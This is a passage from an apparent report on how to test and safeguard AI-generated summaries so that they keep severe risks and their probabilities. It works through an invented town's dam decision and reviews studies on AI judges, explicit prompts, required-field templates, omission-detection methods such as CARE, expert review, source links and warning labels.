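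Rating scales are a weaker substitute. Carling and colleagues subtracted the importance of the two drawbacks from the importance of avoiding disease, each rated on a 100-point scale. The average was −26, although two-thirds of people at first chose the drug. Because the score subtracts two drawbacks from one benefit, zero does not mean indifference. A tester can still use the score to identify people with similar values and see whether the text changed their choices. In a related trial about antibiotics for a sore throat, *The Effect of Alternative Graphical Displays*, switching between two bar graphs changed the odds of deciding to see a doctor about as much as a 68-point difference in value scores did.

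*Making the “Right” Health Care Decisions* (2009), an editorial, cites an argument that shared decision making suits choices where the risks and benefits are large or nearly equal. Reasonable people will disagree about those choices, and readers of a good summary should divide in about the same proportions as readers of the full document.

### When the source gives no probabilities

Regret cannot be calculated without probabilities, but a tester can often find the probability at which the choice changes. For the town, this is the break-even chance of about 0.55% mentioned earlier, which is $8.2 million (the gain minus the expected smaller damage) divided by $1,500 million (the cost of the catastrophe). The tester can then ask an engineer whether the true chance is clearly above or below that figure, which is easier to answer than what the exact chance is.

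If the engineer can offer only a range, the tester can calculate the regret at each end. For the earlier range of 0.1% to 3%:

| Vote | Regret if the chance is 0.1% | Regret if the chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | $36.8 million |
| Refuse | $6.7 million | 0 |

A cautious council would refuse, because refusing makes its largest possible regret much smaller. That conclusion depends heavily on the top of the range, so it is open to the old complaint about worst-case analysis that somebody can always propose a higher figure.

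When nobody can defend even a range for an outcome's probability, the tester should drop the regret calculation and check whether the summary describes the outcome and states that its probability is unknown. Readers who understood the summary should answer "nobody knows" when asked how likely the outcome is. A reader who answers "very unlikely" has come away with a belief that the document does not support.

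### When can an AI judge stand in for people?

AI judges are cheap, and Huang and colleagues recommend AI investors as standard evaluators because people's decisions are noisy and hard to reproduce, but their own results are a reason for caution. The table shows the average accuracy of stock picks made from end-of-day reports. GPT-4o wrote about companies that the journalists had chosen.

| Who picked the stocks | Journalists' reports | GPT-4o's reports |
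|---|---|---|
| Three people | 46.9% | 54.8% |
| Three AI models | 61.9% | 57.8% |

All three people did better with GPT-4o's reports, while all three AI models did better with the journalists', so an AI judge would have picked the reports that helped people less. Three people are too few for a firm conclusion, but an AI judge's consistency doesn't guarantee its accuracy.

AI readers can also extract more from a text than people can. Hsu and Tan's model picked the better restaurant 85.5% of the time, while people using the same summaries did barely better than chance. An AI judge might well detect the importance of a caveat that most councillors would skim past, and so approve a summary that doesn't work for them. It might also fill a gap in the summary with information it already has about dam failures.

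Judging what a particular reader wants is no easier. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) had 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, ask questions from their own work and choose between AI summaries of the research. None of the automatic scores agreed with their choices much more often than chance. Agreement ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and AI judges given the reader's background did no better. The judges were Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Prometheus-7B, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. Readers' preferences are also an imperfect standard, because people often like summaries that teach them less.

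The same researchers tested the scores themselves by altering good summaries in known ways, such as adding irrelevant sentences or restoring a summary one sentence at a time, and checking whether each score changed as it should. No score passed every check. A team testing consequence summaries could similarly delete the worst case from a good summary and reject any AI judge whose score hardly changes.

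AI models are better suited to step 2 of the test, which checks whether a summary includes a particular outcome, but they still make mistakes. On a similar task for OmitEHR, GPT-5-mini agreed with each of two clinicians about 70% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with each other 81% of the time. A person should therefore check every severe outcome, which is quick because the list is short.

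People should read at least some of the summaries to provide the votes and estimates. If an AI judge and a few hundred people rank the same summaries in the same order, and the judge detects when the worst case is missing, a team could reasonably use the judge to screen the rest. The team would need to repeat the comparison for each new subject and each new model, since agreement between the judge and people on summaries about heart drugs is weak evidence that they would agree on summaries about dams.

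## Which safeguards keep the downsides in?

It makes sense to test a leaflet on hundreds of readers when thousands of patients will receive it. Most AI summaries are written on demand for one reader, so any safeguard has to come from the request, a check on the draft, or the reader. Researchers have tried all three, but rarely on severe outcomes.

### Asking for the numbers

One free safeguard is a more explicit prompt. Ahamed, Ash and Matthews, in *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, tested whether ChatGPT-4 would carry risk information from research papers into patient handouts. For each of six procedures, including chemotherapy, mammography and liver biopsy, they uploaded a patient article from Harvard Health Publishing and a scientific paper. In the six papers, they counted 50 items that a handout could use: 30 figures, 13 side effects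 missing from the patient articles, and 7 research findings.

They then tried two prompts. In the standard one, they told ChatGPT-4 to imagine being a doctor explaining the risks to an average patient, and set a word limit. In the explicit one, they kept the role and the limit, but named both files and allowed the model to include details from the paper that made the text clearer or added important risk information.

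| Items carried over | Standard request | Explicit request |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Additional side effects | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Research findings | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Both requests had the same word limit, so it cannot explain the omissions. A repeat with GPT-5 gave almost the same result. The paper dates all its experiments to December 2024, but the repeat must have come later, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

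ChatGPT-4 also dropped every percentage when it had only the scientific paper and the standard request. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, but ChatGPT-4 wrote in the handout that they "may feel very tired or weak". A resident who uploads one long report and asks for a plain version is making much the same request. Ahamed and colleagues did not try an explicit request with a single document, so their remedy is untested in the most common case.

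The researchers also gave credit for almost anything that carried over into the handouts. One of the seven findings was that fasting may reduce the side effects of chemotherapy, and a patient who stopped eating because of one 2014 paper could come to harm. The researchers did not check the handouts for clinical accuracy or show them to patients. The printed chemotherapy percentages range from 14% to 95%, so they are little evidence of whether a model would keep a 1-in-2,000 chance of death.

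Asking a model to add risks without giving it the numbers is less safe. *Large language models and artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of AI-written clinic letters, describes an experiment in which models had to add the complications that surgical guidelines recommend mentioning. Compliance ranged from 52% to 92% for ChatGPT-4 and from 30% to 53% for Google's Bard. ChatGPT called every complication "rare", including wound infection, which follows 16% of breast reductions. By the regulators' definition, "rare" understates that risk at least 160-fold. The average reader takes the word to mean about 10%, so would still underestimate the risk, but by much less.

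Allowing longer summaries may help a little. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), longer summaries tended to be more complete and helpful, but no more faithful.

One safeguard is to ask the AI for "the worst outcome in the report and its probability." A reader can do this without an expert's help and without already knowing what that outcome is. But the reader has to think to ask, and nobody appears to have tested such a request on a long technical report.

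### Templates with required fields

A hospital, agency or developer can spare readers that effort by building the questions into a fixed template. Four fields would cover much of what a consequence summary tends to leave out.

| Field | Entry for the invented town |
|---|---|
| Worst outcome | A catastrophic failure causing $1.5 billion in damage, which would bankrupt the town |
| Probability | 1%, though it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 3% |
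| Who bears it | Mostly the families living below the dam |
| What is unknown | Whether further study would narrow that range |

The main advantage of a template with labelled boxes is that it makes omissions visible. A councillor can see that a box marked "worst outcome" is empty, but has no way to tell from two smooth sentences that something was left out. The drug facts box works the same way, except that people fill it in.

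No one appears to have published a test of AI models with these four fields. In the closest study, *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) wrote separate templates for doctors, patients and insurers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used them to summarise 200 clinical trials in 150 to 200 words each. The templates required the models to add nothing that was not in the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

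The prohibition on unsupported claims did not work well. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on avoiding such claims, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3. The average was 1.55, so at least 23 summaries received a 1. Giving the models ten related research abstracts as background raised the share of supported sentences by only 1.3 percentage points.

The template could not do much for risks either, because the record the models worked from had seven fields and none was for side effects. Williams wanted patients to get a fair comparison of risks and benefits, but unless the trial's results happened to mention harm, a model could at best state that the information was missing.

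A field for unknowns seems worth including in the summary template, because models may otherwise leave them out. *Digital Patient Decision Aids for Endometriosis Management*, a review, compared five AI-generated decision aids with five developed by health experts. All ten listed the options with their pros and cons, but none of the AI-generated ones reported how uncertain the outcomes were. Three of the experts' aids did so in numbers and the other two in words. However, a model may invent something to fill the field. DeepSeek-V4-pro, given a list of topics to cover in the Beijing consent forms, invented details about patients. The template should therefore allow the answer "the report does not say".

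Software could enforce the fields, but the threshold matters. *Autonomous Assessment of Medical Consent Forms* describes an automatic scorer that penalises a form if it matches fewer than half of the reference texts on serious risks, so a form could omit the deadliest complication and still avoid the penalty. *A Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Patient Education* proposes a standard prompt with seven required elements and mandatory safety content, but does not test it.

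A council could require the four fields in every summary it receives, at almost no cost, and a resident could paste the same fields into a chatbot. The protection would then depend on whether the model finds the right entry for each field.

### Asking a second model what is missing

Another cheap option is to have a second AI model compare the draft with its source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often an AI judge scored the damaged note lower than the intact one. Guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79 to 94% for added or altered facts and 50 to 63% for omissions.

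Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not help much. Fox and colleagues think the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and named the missing fact, with false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. A cheaper version that did everything in one request found 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of intact notes.

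Even the better version missed nearly two-thirds of the damaged notes. Readers can still apply the lesson for free by asking a chatbot to list every harm in the report and check each one against the summary. This has some chance of working, whereas asking the chatbot whether it left anything out is close to useless.

### How CARE flags omissions

The most developed safeguard also checks piece by piece, and adds a statistical limit on how much the check may miss. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, leave the AI summary as it is and flag source sentences that a clinician should look at again. The system works in four steps:

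1. **Label past cases.** GPT-5 reads documents that already have a human-written summary. For each source sentence, it decides whether a good summary should contain the information and whether the AI summary does. An important sentence that the AI summary does not cover is an omission.
2. **Score the sentences.** A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, rates each sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. The ratings average out to scores between 0 and 1.
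3. **Set two thresholds.** The system will flag a sentence only if it scores high enough on both importance and likely absence from the summary. It tries pairs of thresholds on the labelled cases, beginning with the pair that flags everything and moving towards stricter ones. It stops at the first pair that fails a statistical test, and keeps whichever passing pair flags the fewest sentences.
4. **Flag new documents.** The system scores each new document in the same way and highlights the sentences that pass both thresholds.

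The test in step 3 concerns this quantity, averaged over documents:

missed share = omissions left unflagged ÷ all omissions in the document

Bedi and colleagues set the limit at 15%, with 95% confidence, which requires at least 19 labelled documents. If the true average were 15%, a perfect record would still occur about 5.4% of the time with 18 documents, just above the 5% allowed, and about 4.6% of the time with 19.

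Suppose GPT-5-mini rated the sentence about the town's 1% chance of catastrophe "essential" three times and "relevant" twice. "Essential" counts as 1 and "relevant" as 0.5, so the sentence's importance score is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.8. If all five coverage ratings were "omitted", its absence score is 1. Both scores are well above the thresholds used for notes of doctors' visits, 0.15 and 0.05, so the system would flag the sentence.

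Thresholds that low also flag many other sentences. Across five kinds of medical document, the system missed an average of 2 to 10% of omissions, well within the limit, but it flagged 26 to 29% of the source sentences in the two kinds of short document and 62 to 72% in the three kinds of long one. In records of hospital stays, which averaged 358 sentences, it flagged 236, so a reader who had to reread every flagged sentence would gain little from the summary.

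Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper tried an earlier version of CARE in 75 reviews. They highlighted important content missing from the summary, with CARE's flags in 37 reviews and without them in 38.

| Omissions found | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| By the clinicians themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| By CARE's flags | – | 56.7% |
| By either | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

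The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% in omissions found includes those that CARE flagged but the clinician ignored. The clinicians' own improvement could be chance (P = .08). They highlighted only about half of what CARE flagged, understandably, since fewer than one flag in five was a true omission by GPT-5's labels. In GPT-5's check of the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. The flags showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence that they made the final summaries more complete.

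### What the guarantee leaves out

CARE's limit applies to an average over many documents, so the missed share can be much higher in any one document. In the long documents, CARE missed at least one omission in 56 to 94% of cases. The missed share also counts all omissions equally. If the town's summary had left out twenty important sentences and CARE had flagged all but the one about the catastrophe, the missed share would be 5%, well within the limit.

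The system may also set thresholds that miss rare catastrophes, because these have little effect on the average miss rate. Suppose 2 of 100 labelled documents describe a possible catastrophe, and it is the only thing omitted from each summary. Thresholds that missed both omissions would raise the average by only two percentage points. Bedi and colleagues note that the method can weight omissions by severity, but they had no clinically validated weights to use. For a decision about a dam, the expected damage from each outcome would be an obvious starting point for the weights.

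The guarantee also applies only to what the labels mark as important. On 15 notes of doctors' visits, the missed share was 6.7% when one clinician judged what mattered and 21.0% when another did. GPT-5's labels rely on human-written summaries, which are also imperfect. Fox and colleagues audited 45 clinician-written notes from the same collection and found that every one differed materially from the consultation it described. Like OmitEHR, CARE could therefore inherit any habit past writers had of leaving out rare disasters.

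Finally, the mathematics assumes that new documents resemble the labelled ones. When Bedi and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption by applying thresholds from one kind of medical document to another, the missed share stayed under 15% in 19 of 20 combinations and was 15.5% in the other. That is reassuring for hospitals, but impact statements differ far more from discharge notes than medical documents do from each other.

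An agency or hospital has to set up CARE. Processing 100 of the longest records to set thresholds cost about $114, and each new record cost $0.87, so the main expense is the reader's time. CARE does not protect a resident who is alone with a summary, because a resident who could tell which of 236 flagged sentences mattered would hardly need it.

### Review by an expert

Researchers who study AI-written patient texts commonly recommend that an expert check them. Krenn, Loder and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that expert review is essential before patients see the texts. In those studies, only experts judged whether lay people would understand the texts. *Patient-Perceived and Record-Based Concordance of AI-Generated Perioperative Information After Total Hip Arthroplasty* recommends that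 clinicians look deliberately for complications the text omits.

In the CARE reviews, the three clinicians found 70%, 63% and 20% of the omissions without flags, although finding them was their task. People do not seem to miss omissions more often than factual errors, as the AI judges do, since Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught both about equally often. But one reviewer's signature guarantees little if another would have found three times as many omissions. An expert might do better by listing the severe outcomes in the source before opening the summary, as in step 1 of the test for consequence summaries, though this too needs testing.

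If checking takes 11.4 minutes a document, a ward that discharges 20 patients a day would need nearly four hours of a clinician's time each day. Checking a summary for a whole town takes much less time per reader, because one engineer could check it in an afternoon for every resident. The council should choose the engineer, since a reviewer working for the agency that wants the project has a reason to let a mild description of its downsides stand.

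It is not yet clear how much patients benefit from AI translations of their medical documents. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for two randomised trials in Dresden. They will mainly test whether giving patients a translation before they see the doctor improves the conversation. A reviewer will check the translations for medical accuracy, a safeguard that people using a chatbot at home don't have.

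### Links to the source

Developers can attach a link to each statement so that readers can check it, but few readers do. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. With ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, they hovered about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Participants were satisfied with the answers even when a system's references were less accurate.

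*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which checking sources helped people judge when to rely on an AI answer but did not stop them from relying on wrong answers. Some answers have no sources to check. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results for 3,481 medical questions, and 327 of the overviews cited no source.

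A more basic limit is that links only support what a summary includes, so they would not have led the councillors to the catastrophe that the town's summary left out. Links would be more useful in a template with an entry for the worst outcome. "Worst outcome: see page 412" would send readers to the passage that matters most, and an opponent of the project could disprove "none found" if it were false.

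### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. One group saw only the generic line. The other four first read cards about the risks of AI models, each with an example conversation. The cards described either general risks or risks specific to health, and two of the four groups also read how the models work. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, with answers by GPT-5.2.

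Average trust in AI for health information was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who did not. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones, and explaining how the models work made no clear difference. People who read the cards were no more confident about when to rely on AI, scoring 3.85 compared with 3.97 for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

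People who knew least about AI started with the most trust and the most confidence in their own judgement. The cards reduced both in this group, while people who knew more became more confident. The researchers measured knowledge with two quiz questions and made at least ten comparisons of this kind. The result for confidence (P = .001) is strong enough to hold after correcting for that many comparisons, but the result for trust (P = .033) may not be.

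Every group in the experiment saw at least the generic line, so the results cannot show whether that line has any effect. The experiment also did not measure whether people relied on the right answers. A warning lowers trust in good summaries as well as bad ones, and a councillor who trusts the town's summary slightly less still does not know about the 1% chance. Many participants wrote that they should verify important information, but they rarely wrote what they would verify or how.

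Scepticism may not protect readers much. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, people were sceptical of the AI summaries, but the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way.

Zhou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, connecting a warning to a concrete action. In a consequence summary, the warning could read, "Ask what the worst outcome in the report is, how likely it is, and which page describes it." A developer could easily add that line, and it would reach readers who have no expert to consult. It would help only if the model found the answer, which the older models in the NEPAQuAD test often failed to do in long impact statements.
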